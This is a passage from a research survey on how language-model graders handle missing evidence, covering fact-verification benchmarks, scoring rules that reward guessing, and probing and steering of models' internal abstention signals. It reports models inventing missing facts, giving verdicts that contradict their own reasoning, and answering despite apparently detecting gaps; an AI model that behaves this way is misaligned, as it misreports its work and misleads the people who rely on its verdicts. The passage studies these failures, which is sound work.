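Fact verification, the task in FEVER, is closer to compliance grading because each claim serves as a criterion. A claim labelled "not enough information" has no deciding passage, so the researchers who build the test must choose what to show instead. Some use a fixed phrase saying that there is no evidence, and others use a passage about something else. A model can learn to recognise either one without learning to judge whether evidence is sufficient.

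Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured how much this choice matters. They took scientific claims from the SciFact dataset and varied the evidence in the "not enough information" examples while keeping the supported and refuted examples comparable. Two of the five kinds of evidence were hard. One was passages that a keyword search ranked highly for the claim but that did not settle it. The other was sentences from a paper cited for the claim, but not the sentences that settle it.

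The researchers trained DeBERTa, a text classifier much smaller than a modern chatbot, on examples with the fixed phrase. It scored a perfect 1.0 on new examples of the same kind. It scored 0 on both hard kinds because it never output "not enough information". Two other classifiers gave the same results, as did every repetition with a different random starting point.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on 54 hard examples that two people had checked. The models included Qwen2.5 7B, a general language model that can do the task from a prompt alone.

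| Model | "Not enough information" examples in training | Hard examples recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Fixed phrase | 0% |
| DeBERTa | Unrelated passages | 22% |
| DeBERTa | Near misses | 69% |
| DeBERTa | Mix of all five kinds | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None, prompt only | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed phrase | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mix of all five kinds | 86% |

DeBERTa fits the view when its training data are poor, but Qwen does not, at least before training. Part of Qwen's 96% comes from overusing the label, since it answered "not enough information" in 45% of all cases when the correct share was 35%. Even so, Qwen is a small model, and it recognised nearly all the near misses with only a prompt, until training on bad examples destroyed that ability. Training can therefore cause the failure to notice, and an organisation that fine-tunes its own grader on blank forms labelled "cannot tell"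 may make it worse at the cases that matter.

Given this result, a high abstention recall on a benchmark means little until the reader knows what the graders saw in the undecidable cases. Hard undecidable cases also have to be built carefully. When people checked 250 candidates, they found that about one in nine was supported, refuted, ambiguous or otherwise invalid.

### What a fuller evidence store does

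*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* incidentally found a similar contrast when a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters checked claims from FEVER and its harder successor, FEVER 2.0. At first the system could search only a small store of the passages that annotators had marked as evidence. The 65 claims labelled "not enough information" had contributed no passages. The system got one wrong out of the 39 whose subject was absent from the store, and 15 wrong out of the other 26, for which the store contained sentences that annotators had marked for a related claim.

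The researchers then replaced the small store with all of Wikipedia, so that the system could find pages on the subject of every claim. Correct "not enough information" verdicts fell from 24 to 6 of 34 on FEVER and from 25 to 8 of 31 on FEVER 2.0. In nearly all the errors, the system gave a decisive verdict. Accuracy on the claims with evidence hardly changed.

This is the best support for the view among prompted models, but Wikipedia is so large that some of the new verdicts may rest on a passage the annotators missed, in which case the label is wrong and the grader is right. The researchers did not check for this. It is less of a concern for the 26 claims in the small store, which held about 50 passages per dataset, all picked by annotators.

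The same system also abstained when it shouldn't have. With the small store, it labelled 34 claims "not enough information" although the annotators had found them supported or refuted, and in 33 of these cases the grader had the complete evidence. The grader itself abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it gave a verdict, but the rules that checked its answers overturned it. One of the 15 abstentions was defensible, since the grader had only declined to infer from a film's description as science fiction that it was not horror. Still, telling the grader to abstain more can't fix it, because it already abstains on some claims that the evidence settles, as well as guessing on claims that the evidence doesn't.

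### Failed search and failed judgement

In practice, a fact-checking system may go wrong before the grader reads anything, because the search did not find the right page. Search was rarely the cause of errors with the small stores, which also covered 100 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. Of 62 errors on claims that had evidence, 56 occurred when the grader had all of it. With the full collections, errors rose to 90, and in 68 of them the grader did not receive some of the annotators' evidence. Some of those 68 may not be search failures, because other pages might have contained the same facts.

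Scores on the "not enough evidence" class also look very low in the contests research teams have entered using AVeriTeC claims. In the first contest, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), systems averaged 0.06 on this class, compared with 0.36 on supported and 0.32 on refuted claims. The best system reached 0.31. For the second contest, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.03, with no system above 0.1.

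These scores are weaker evidence about graders than they seem. A verdict earns credit only if the evidence submitted with it sufficiently matches the annotators' own, so a system that abstained correctly after a different search still gets zero. Some teams also removed the label. In the first contest, the team Papelo did so because its model chose the label too often, which is the opposite of what the view predicts. Teams could gain little in score by keeping the label, since only 4.2% of the claims in the second contest had it.

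A smaller exercise in the second contest is more informative. People read the evidence that the systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. When people chose "not enough evidence", the systems did so only 24% of the time. They answered "refuted" in 41% of these cases and "supported" in 30%. Search can't explain this gap, because the people and the systems judged the same text. However, the percentages are based on about 37 cases, and some systems could not have abstained because their makers had dropped the "not enough evidence" label.

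Better material helps models find the right verdict. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models claims that the website PolitiFact had rated, and allowed them to answer "Not Enough Information". On a scale from 0 to 1, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from the claim alone and up to 0.90 with summaries of PolitiFact's articles. However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right summary could copy the answer. The score left out abstentions because no claim in the set had "Not Enough Information" as its correct label.

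### A record with missing entries

Auditors often give a grader a register as well as documents, such as a list of valid certificates or of laws that later laws have replaced, and these registers have gaps. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what graders do when the register lacks an entry that the documents suggest should be there.

An answer met the criterion if the document it cited was still in force on a given date. The documents were RFCs, the numbered texts that define internet standards, and their publisher keeps an exact index of which RFC replaced which. Shah and colleagues drew 48 replacements from the index and wrote an answer for each that wrongly cited the replaced document. They added three kinds of correct answer as matched controls. The first cited the successor, the second cited the old document but was judged for a date before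 its replacement existed, and the third cited an old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

The controls identify graders that reject anything old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B rejected 42 of the 48 replaced citations, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 citations that were correct on their date.

In the main test, each grader was given the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but not the sentences stating that one had replaced the other. A grader could usually infer the replacement, because a new RFC tends to repeat much of the old one's abstract. In some runs the grader also received a line from an amendment record. When the record was correct, each of the four graders caught 47 or 48 of the 48 replacements. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that the line for 24 replaced documents read "in force". The table shows how many of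 these 24 each grader caught, counting only cases where it gave the replacement as its reason.

| Grader | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record marked as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
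| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every grader did worse with the damaged record than with no record. Gemini missed 23 of the 24 replaced citations, GPT-5.5 and Claude 15 each, and Gemma all 24. A second random choice of deletions gave the same pattern. Nearly all the missed citations passed without comment.

It is understandable that graders trusted the words "in force", which were false. But they also missed most of the replacements when the wording was "no replacement recorded", which was true. They took the lack of an entry to mean there had been no replacement. An auditor would make the same error by treating a supplier's absence from a list of revoked certificates as proof that the supplier has a valid certificate.

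Labelling the record as incomplete brought three of the graders back to about the level they had reached from the documents alone, but it also brought back their false alarms. With no record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 documents that a newer one had only updated. It flagged none when the record correctly read "in force", and 8 again when the warning was added. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning made graders switch from the record to the documents, rather than weigh one against the other.

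Even without the record, the graders relied heavily on how similar the two documents looked. When the titles were nearly identical, Claude caught 30 of 33 replacements and Gemma caught 29. When the titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 and Gemma only 2. Every updated document that a grader wrongly flagged had a near-identical title. Similarity is a fair clue among RFCs, but it would be a poor one for contracts because an amendment may look nothing like the agreement it changes.

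### Failing to detect a gap and failing to report it

A grader's final verdict does not always match its reasoning. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, one claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The grader wrote that the evidence refuted the claim, then entered "supported" as its verdict. Eight of the ten models in that study produced such contradictions. The wrong verdicts on the Wikipedia claims could therefore come from a grader that overlooked the missing evidence or from one that noticed it and entered the wrong verdict. The sharp difference between the 39 claims with nothing on their subject and the 26 with related sentences makes the first explanation more likely.

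The trained classifiers show the clearest failures to detect missing evidence. On the 54 hard examples, DeBERTa trained on the fixed phrase assigned "not enough information" an average probability of 1.3%. A model that had detected the gap and narrowly favoured another label would have given this one a higher probability. The network might still contain some trace of the gap, as the rival view holds, but nothing in the output reflects it. The invented image descriptions in the PDF tests are also evidence of a failure to detect, because a model that had detected that it had no descriptions would have had no reason to criticise their wording.

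Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to mention the record largely because the form gave it no way to report a conflict. In a follow-up run, Shah and colleagues added one option to the form, which let graders object that the record and the evidence disagree or that the document's status can't be confirmed. The graders received no new evidence, yet Gemini chose this option for 14 of the 24 replaced documents and almost never for a correct citation. It had evidently detected many of the conflicts that it did not report on the original form. GPT-5.5 used the new option twice, Gemma three times and Claude never, so the missing option does not explain most of their failures to mention the record. The researchers had not planned this run, and it used only one wording.

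A grader's result after a warning is weaker evidence of what it had already noticed. GPT-5.5 caught 23 of 24 replacements after a warning, so it could find the conflict once it had a reason to look, but it may not have looked before. The figures from Joren and colleagues fit this reading too. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on only 18.6% of questions when its task was to answer them, but the published accuracy figures imply that it recognised 49 of 53 insufficient contexts when its task was to label them. The two figures come from different questions, but an inability to recognise gaps is unlikely to explain the low abstention rate.

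The strongest form of this view is therefore wrong for most prompted models. They can notice a gap even when the text is related, since small models abstained on on-topic passages when told to, and Qwen recognised near misses from a prompt. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a grader often does not check whether the evidence is complete unless something in the task makes it check. If so, an auditor could gain a good deal by asking separately whether the evidence is sufficient before asking for a verdict. This may not help with weaker graders. Gemma caught 13 of the 24 replacements from the documents alone, but 5 when given the record and a plain warning that the record was incomplete.

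## The view that graders notice the gap and answer anyway

In the tests by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro may have seldom abstained because it checked the passages only when its task was to label them. The rival view is that it noticed the gap either way but reported it only when asked to. On this view, the model represents internally that a case is undecidable as it produces a verdict, but training has rewarded answers so heavily that it gives a pass or fail anyway.

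If graders notice the gap and answer anyway, they need a reason or permission to report gaps, rather than practice at finding them. This view claims that training rewards guessing and that the model has the information it fails to report. The two claims need separate evidence. The second, loosely called "noticing", means that the model's internal state differs between cases the evidence can settle and cases it can't, in a way the model could act on.

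### Why a guess pays

A team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech set out the incentive argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. Students face the same incentive in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

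Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or invented details gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can score higher than admitting to not knowing.

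This scoring can change which model looks better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

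The proposed fix is to deduct points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The threshold *t* is thus the confidence a model needs before answering is worthwhile. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version prints 2 by mistake). A model with a confidence of 0.6 would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. Under the usual scoring, it would expect to gain 0.6 by answering.

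| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The top row is a coin flip, which is enough to produce a pass or fail. A grader that guesses between two verdicts will be right about half the time, whereas someone who guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the grader scores an average of half a point on each undecidable case. With a penalty of 1 it breaks even, and with anything higher it loses points.

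A penalty works less well when one verdict is much more common than the other. In the PFAS study by Adam and colleagues, a grader that read nothing and always answered "low" would be right 92% of the time and would still gain about 0.18 points per case with a penalty of 9. Under the formula, the grader should answer because its confidence exceeds 0.9, although an auditor would call every rating unsupported.

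A benchmark for graders therefore needs undecidable cases in which "cannot tell" is scored as correct. The PDF tests by Kumar and colleagues had them, but AIReg-Bench did not. Some general benchmarks also have them, including one on social bias that Kalai and colleagues mention. One of its questions describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. But that benchmark is on a separate safety leaderboard, not among the scores that companies put in their announcements.

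The argument shows that popular benchmarks reward guessing. Because developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, Kalai and colleagues infer that this has shaped the models, but they don't measure the effect.

### Telling models how they will be scored

If models guess because they treat every question as an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers, describing a different scoring rule should change how often they abstain. Kalai and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by adding a note to each SimpleQA question saying that an abstention would earn a fraction *t* of a point, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. All four models abstained more as *t* rose, but when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, each would have scored higher by abstaining on all 4,326 questions.

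When the note contained the opposite instruction, never to abstain, the share of questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a more detailed test in November 2026 on small models with public weights. The 12 checkpoints came from three training stages of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. They answered 1,000 trivia questions from memory. At *t* = 0.75, all 12 averaged between −1.08 and −0.23 points per question, below the 0 they would have earned by always abstaining.

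Scores below zero may reflect a model's low accuracy rather than poor decisions about when to abstain. When forced to answer, these checkpoints were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions. Checking whether a model abstains more when the threshold goes up is a better test of those decisions. Moon ran this test on 500 of the questions, with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

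| Average abstention, 12 checkpoints | No scoring rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 did not increase abstention in either row, and it reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points in the row without the extra line. On average, a checkpoint declined to answer 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of its own confidence could justify.

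Moon then removed the need to estimate confidence by giving each checkpoint a question, its own answer and the stated probability that the answer was correct. The checkpoint had to give the answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. When the prompt described an unnamed quiz question without showing any text, the average rose to 0.182.

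Larger models did somewhat better. OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters averaged 0.33 points at *t* = 0.75, which beat always abstaining. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded to probabilities supplied in the prompt, but a higher threshold hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers. Training helped only partly. After Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with rules at two thresholds, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5, which it had seen in training, and only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%.

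These results don't refute the claim about training, since one sentence in a prompt wouldn't necessarily override a habit learned over a whole training run. They do show that stating a penalty is a poor remedy for small graders, and that a jump in abstention after a change of wording is weak evidence that the grader now weighs its evidence. However, the questions tested memory, while a grader has to judge a document in front of it. Models may be better at recognizing when to be unsure about a document than about a remembered fact.

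### What reasoning training does to abstention

Comparing models before and after a stage of training tests the incentive argument more directly. *AbstentionBench* made this comparison in a survey of 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some were unanswerable because they rested on a false premise or concerned events after the model's training. The category closest to an undecidable case in grading is "underspecified context", where the text given with a question lacks a detail needed to answer it.

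Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers often train them on maths and coding problems, rewarding them when a program confirms the final answer. This is close to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: a DeepSeek R1 model with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training. It fell even on maths and science questions, the main subjects of that training. In one example, s1.1 invented the missing quantity and used it to solve the problem.

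Increasing s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Tulu 3's developers published a checkpoint after each training stage, which shows where the losses occur. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and from human preferences, then declined in the stage that rewarded verified answers. That fits the incentive argument well. For underspecified contexts, though, the sharp drop came earlier, while the model was learning from example answers. The researchers suggest that those examples included few questions with missing context. So in the category that matters most for grading, a lack of practice may explain the guessing just as well as a reward for answers does.

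*AbstentionBench* found that model size made almost no difference to average abstention across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. These results give no reason to expect that switching to a bigger grader from the same family would reduce guessing, though all these models predate 2026.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in pairs from six model families, which is a broader basis for a claim about reasoning training than two pairs. The questions came from AbstentionBench and from a set of school maths problems with one quantity removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as it found a gap. The reasoning models still did worse on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable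 ones, while the ordinary versions did better on the unanswerable ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues marked the sentences about missing information in the models' reasoning and found that the models identified the gap within about the first quarter of it. The models then kept reasoning, often trying repeatedly to solve the problem. By contrast, the 83 people in an experiment took about as long to recognise an unanswerable question as to solve an answerable one. *AbstentionBench* also found that reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their working than in their final answers.

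To discourage the extra steps, Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward that credits correct answers and correct abstentions, and penalises any reasoning after the model has determined whether crucial information is missing. They trained several models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer.

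The improvement is encouraging for anyone who trains graders, but it doesn't come from brevity alone. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the training rewarded models for abstaining on them. The result shows that such training can undo much of the damage, but not whether the long reasoning caused the guessing or only accompanied it.

### Reading a model's internal state

A model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reaches its verdict, and many graders write none. Researchers have therefore studied models' *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property of the input from these numbers. To probe for missing evidence, they record activations for questions known to be answerable or unanswerable, fit the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest, without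 changing the language model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition or leaving an operation undefined. The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" to such problems. On one set of problems, the share of these answers ranged from 17% for a DeepSeek model based on Llama 8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B. The larger model in each family did better, unlike in AbstentionBench, but the range of sizes was narrow. When they failed, the models either made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, in some cases after writing that the problem lacked information.

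The probes were trained on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. Their accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models, well above the models' abstention rate.

Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models' reasoning and demanded an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it could correctly answer "I don't know" at one or more of these interruptions. Models could often explain what was wrong with the problem when asked. Both tests are lenient, because interrupting a long chain of reasoning at many points gives the model many chances to answer correctly, and asking for an explanation reveals that the problem is unanswerable. The models gave the words "I don't know" a lower probability in the failed cases than in the successful ones. This suggests that a weak signal was outweighed by a stronger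 tendency to answer, rather than that the models reached a firm conclusion and withheld it.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) reports a larger gap in vision-language models. The test has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, and half of the questions can't be answered from the photograph. He and Chen asked the questions in two ways. Under direct answering, a model received only the photograph and the question. Under explicit judgement, it had to say whether the question could be answered from the photograph.

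| | Abstention recall | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 open models, answering directly | 11.4% | 0% |
| 8 open models, judging answerability | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| 3 closed models, answering directly | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 closed models, judging answerability | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The rise in recall overstates the models' knowledge, because the closed models also rejected almost a third of the answerable questions once the prompt raised the possibility that a question was unanswerable. Overall accuracy still improved from 57% to 82%. The direct prompt also didn't mention abstaining, whereas the PDF graders had "cannot tell" as an option, so part of this gap may reflect how the models interpreted the task.

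The activations give better evidence. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, He and Chen took the difference between the model's average activations on answerable and unanswerable questions. This difference is a direction in activation space, and a new question's position along it gives an answerability score. They computed the direction while the model was judging answerability, then used it to score activations recorded just before the first word of the reply when the model was answering directly. In 90% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one scored higher, compared with 92% for activations recorded during explicit judgement and 50% expected by chance.

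Before the model began its made-up answer, its activations distinguished the two kinds of question almost as well as when it was asked to tell them apart. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model checks the evidence only when the task prompts it to. However, the result comes from one small model, which was describing photographs rather than judging compliance.

### Signals that the model may not use

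A probe can also detect missing evidence when the model has never judged whether the evidence is sufficient. Activations encode many features of the input, such as its length, its wording and whether a table has blank cells. If any of these correlates with missing evidence, the probe can rely on that feature.

He and Chen demonstrated this on TUBench, an older benchmark whose makers created unanswerable questions by blanking out cells in pictures of tables. A probe on activations for the picture alone was over 99% accurate on that part of the benchmark. The model had not seen the question, so it cannot have judged whether the picture would answer it. The maths problems carry a similar risk, because deleting a condition also changes a problem's length and phrasing. In their own test, He and Chen guarded against this by discarding questions whose wording gave the answer away. On the remaining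 questions, probes with only the question or only the picture did no better than chance, so the 90% must come from how the two fit together.

A probe might read a real signal of missing evidence that has no influence on the reply. To test for influence, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. They do this by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations of one layer, or subtracting it, while the model is running.

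*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* did this with Qwen3-4B for three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a question about something the model can't know, and a harmful request. Each direction came from 64 pairs of queries that differed in only one slot. In one ambiguity pair, one query asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and the other asked when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out. The researchers averaged the activations on each side of the pairs, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to a standard length.

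Subtracting a direction in the middle layers made the model abstain less on ambiguous questions, unknowable questions and harmful requests. Adding it made the model abstain more on both kinds of question, but abstention on harmful requests could not increase because the model already refused all of them. Random directions had no effect. A direction computed from one kind of query also affected abstention on the others, which suggests that the directions share a component.

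Steering therefore shows that some internal signals drive abstention. But adding a direction also made models abstain more often on answerable queries. That would happen if the direction represented "this question has no answer", because the researchers were adding that judgement where it was false. It would also happen if the direction represented a general reluctance to reply. None of the three kinds of query involved a document with something missing.

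Other results are mixed. He and Chen tried training a model to give the same answerability scores during direct answering as during explicit judgement, but its replies barely changed. The objection predicts that the score can change without changing the answer. When they instead trained the model to write a one-letter decision, answerable or unanswerable, before its reply, its accuracy in choosing between answering and abstaining rose from 57% to 86%. This training may have connected an existing signal to the output, or the model may have learned better judgement from the labelled examples.

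Liu and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks the activations for signs that a problem is unsolvable and, when it finds them, nudges the model towards abstaining. Abstention on the problems mentioned above rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. The signal is clearly good enough for outside software to use, but these results don't show whether the model would ever have used it on its own.

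### An experiment that would separate the two views

None of these studies probed a grader while it judged a criterion against a file with missing evidence. Such an experiment could start with three versions of a file. One contains the evidence for the criterion, one lacks it, and one lacks only an irrelevant passage of the same length. The third version stops a probe from succeeding merely by detecting that something was removed. For a benefit claim, researchers could remove the March payslip from one copy and a letter about parking from another.

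Researchers would record the grader's activations just before its verdict, train a probe to detect missing evidence on some criteria, and test it on others. They would then apply the probe to the undecidable cases on which the grader guessed. If it scores these like files with complete evidence, the grader missed the gap. If it scores them like the undecidable cases on which the grader abstained, the grader's activations contained the information. To check that the grader uses this information, they would subtract the probe's direction from the activations in cases where the grader correctly abstained and see whether it starts to guess. Subtracting random directions would serve as a control.

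| Does the probe flag the guessed cases? | Does subtracting the signal turn correct abstentions into guesses? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The grader did not notice the gap |
| Yes | Yes | It noticed the gap and answered anyway |
| Yes | No | The signal is readable, but the grader does not use it |
| No | No | The probe has not found the signal that matters |

A grader could easily notice the gap in some cases and miss it in others. If it guessed on 60 undecidable cases and the probe flagged 45 of them, better incentives might fix up to 45, and the grader would need practice at finding gaps to fix the other 15. The split would probably differ between criteria, as the guesses did in the PDF tests.

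Researchers can only probe a model's activations if its weights are public. With a closed model, they could only ask after each verdict whether the file had contained enough evidence, and that question, like a warning, may prompt the model to check again. Gemma 4 26B, whose weights are public, would be a good candidate because, in tests by Shah and colleagues, it missed replaced documents when it had the amendment record but caught them without it. A probe could show whether its activations still encoded the replacement when it passed the citation.

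## The view that the grader should not decide when to abstain

Better training data and better incentives are both meant to get the grader itself to return "cannot tell" at the right time. A third view holds that models choose an offered "cannot tell" option for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, so the grader should always answer pass or fail, and a rule outside the grader should determine which verdicts stand. Suppose a grader passes a claimant's proof of income with a confidence of 0.62, and the rule accepts only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9. The audit log would then show "cannot tell", although the grader answered "pass".

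The view is right only if models abstain too often when the evidence is enough to decide a case, and their confidence in a forced verdict falls when the evidence is missing.

### Declining questions that have an answer

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, measured overuse of abstention on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gave a set of statements and a conclusion to check against them, much as a grader checks a file against a criterion. The statements proved half of the conclusions true and the other half false. Half the problems came from FLD, a set of computer-generated logic exercises, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English. Three models first chose between "True" and "False", then answered the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option.

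| Problems | Model | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with "Unknown" added | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 53% | 42% |
| FLD | GPT-5.4-nano | 62% | 23% | 69% |
| FLD | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 77% | 54% | 39% |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 75% | 19% |
| FOLIO | GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 72% | 22% |
| FOLIO | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88% | 79% | 15% |

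The third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average. When Ling and colleagues removed it and repeated the problems the models had declined, the models got about 66% right. Yet when asked why they had declined, the models said in 94.6% to 100% of cases that the problem was unanswerable, rather than citing their own limits. A benefits office that relied on such a grader would ask claimants for documents it already had on file.

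The 66% is only 16 points above what tossing a coin would give. A model that could solve a third of the declined problems and guessed on the rest would score about the same. The models were also more selective than the view suggests. The published averages imply that they were right on about 91% of the problems they chose to answer when "Unknown" was available, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. They did tend to abstain on problems they were more likely to get wrong, but the risk came from the difficulty of the problems and not from missing evidence.

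Whether such abstentions are worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. Under the formula from Kalai and colleagues, a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.9 times the reward for a right one. An auditor might be glad to check these cases by hand if the log marked them as difficult.

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often, within 6.2 percentage points. Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option triggers the abstentions, whatever it is called. But one model wrote that it could not determine the answer from the statements and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. That model was already unsure and chose the only option that did not commit it to an answer. The test therefore shows that the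 option's wording hardly matters, but it does not show that the option created the uncertainty.

The models' written reasoning supports the view better. When a model answered "Unknown", a separate classifier still found the correct conclusion in its reasoning in 40.6% of cases. This figure is rough, because the classifier failed to recover the correct label from about a third of the reasoning even when "Unknown" was not an option.

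The effect has limits. The models chose "Unknown" much more often on problems that the statements did leave open, so they were not choosing it at random. On four-option exam questions, they chose it at most 7.4% of the time. Graders choosing between pass and fail also face a two-way choice, which puts them in the affected group, but all the two-way questions here were logic problems, and the type of problem may matter as much as the number of options. Among the versions of Google's Gemma 4 trained to follow instructions, larger models overused "Unknown" less, and the effect had largely disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

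### Models that take any offered way out

A grader can also learn to choose "cannot tell" whenever that option is available. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) calls this *option capture* and studies it in models small enough to run on a phone. Developers often make such models by *distillation*, training a small model on the answers of a larger one.

Rath tested for option capture with 2,376 four-option science questions, each with one correct answer. The models answered each question twice, once as written and once with a fifth option, "Cannot be determined". The fifth option is never correct, so choosing it is always an error. The four-option run shows whether a model can answer the question correctly without the added option.

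Rath trained versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on data that included examples of declining to answer. The examples came from questions about social stereotypes in which the text gave no basis for choosing a person.

| Version of SmolLM2 | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy with the fifth option | Chose "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 76% | 73% | 14% |
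| Trained without examples of declining | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% of training examples decline | 77% | 34% | 63% |
| 7% of training examples decline | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| 5% are pairs: one declines, its twin answers | 75% | 55% | 36% |

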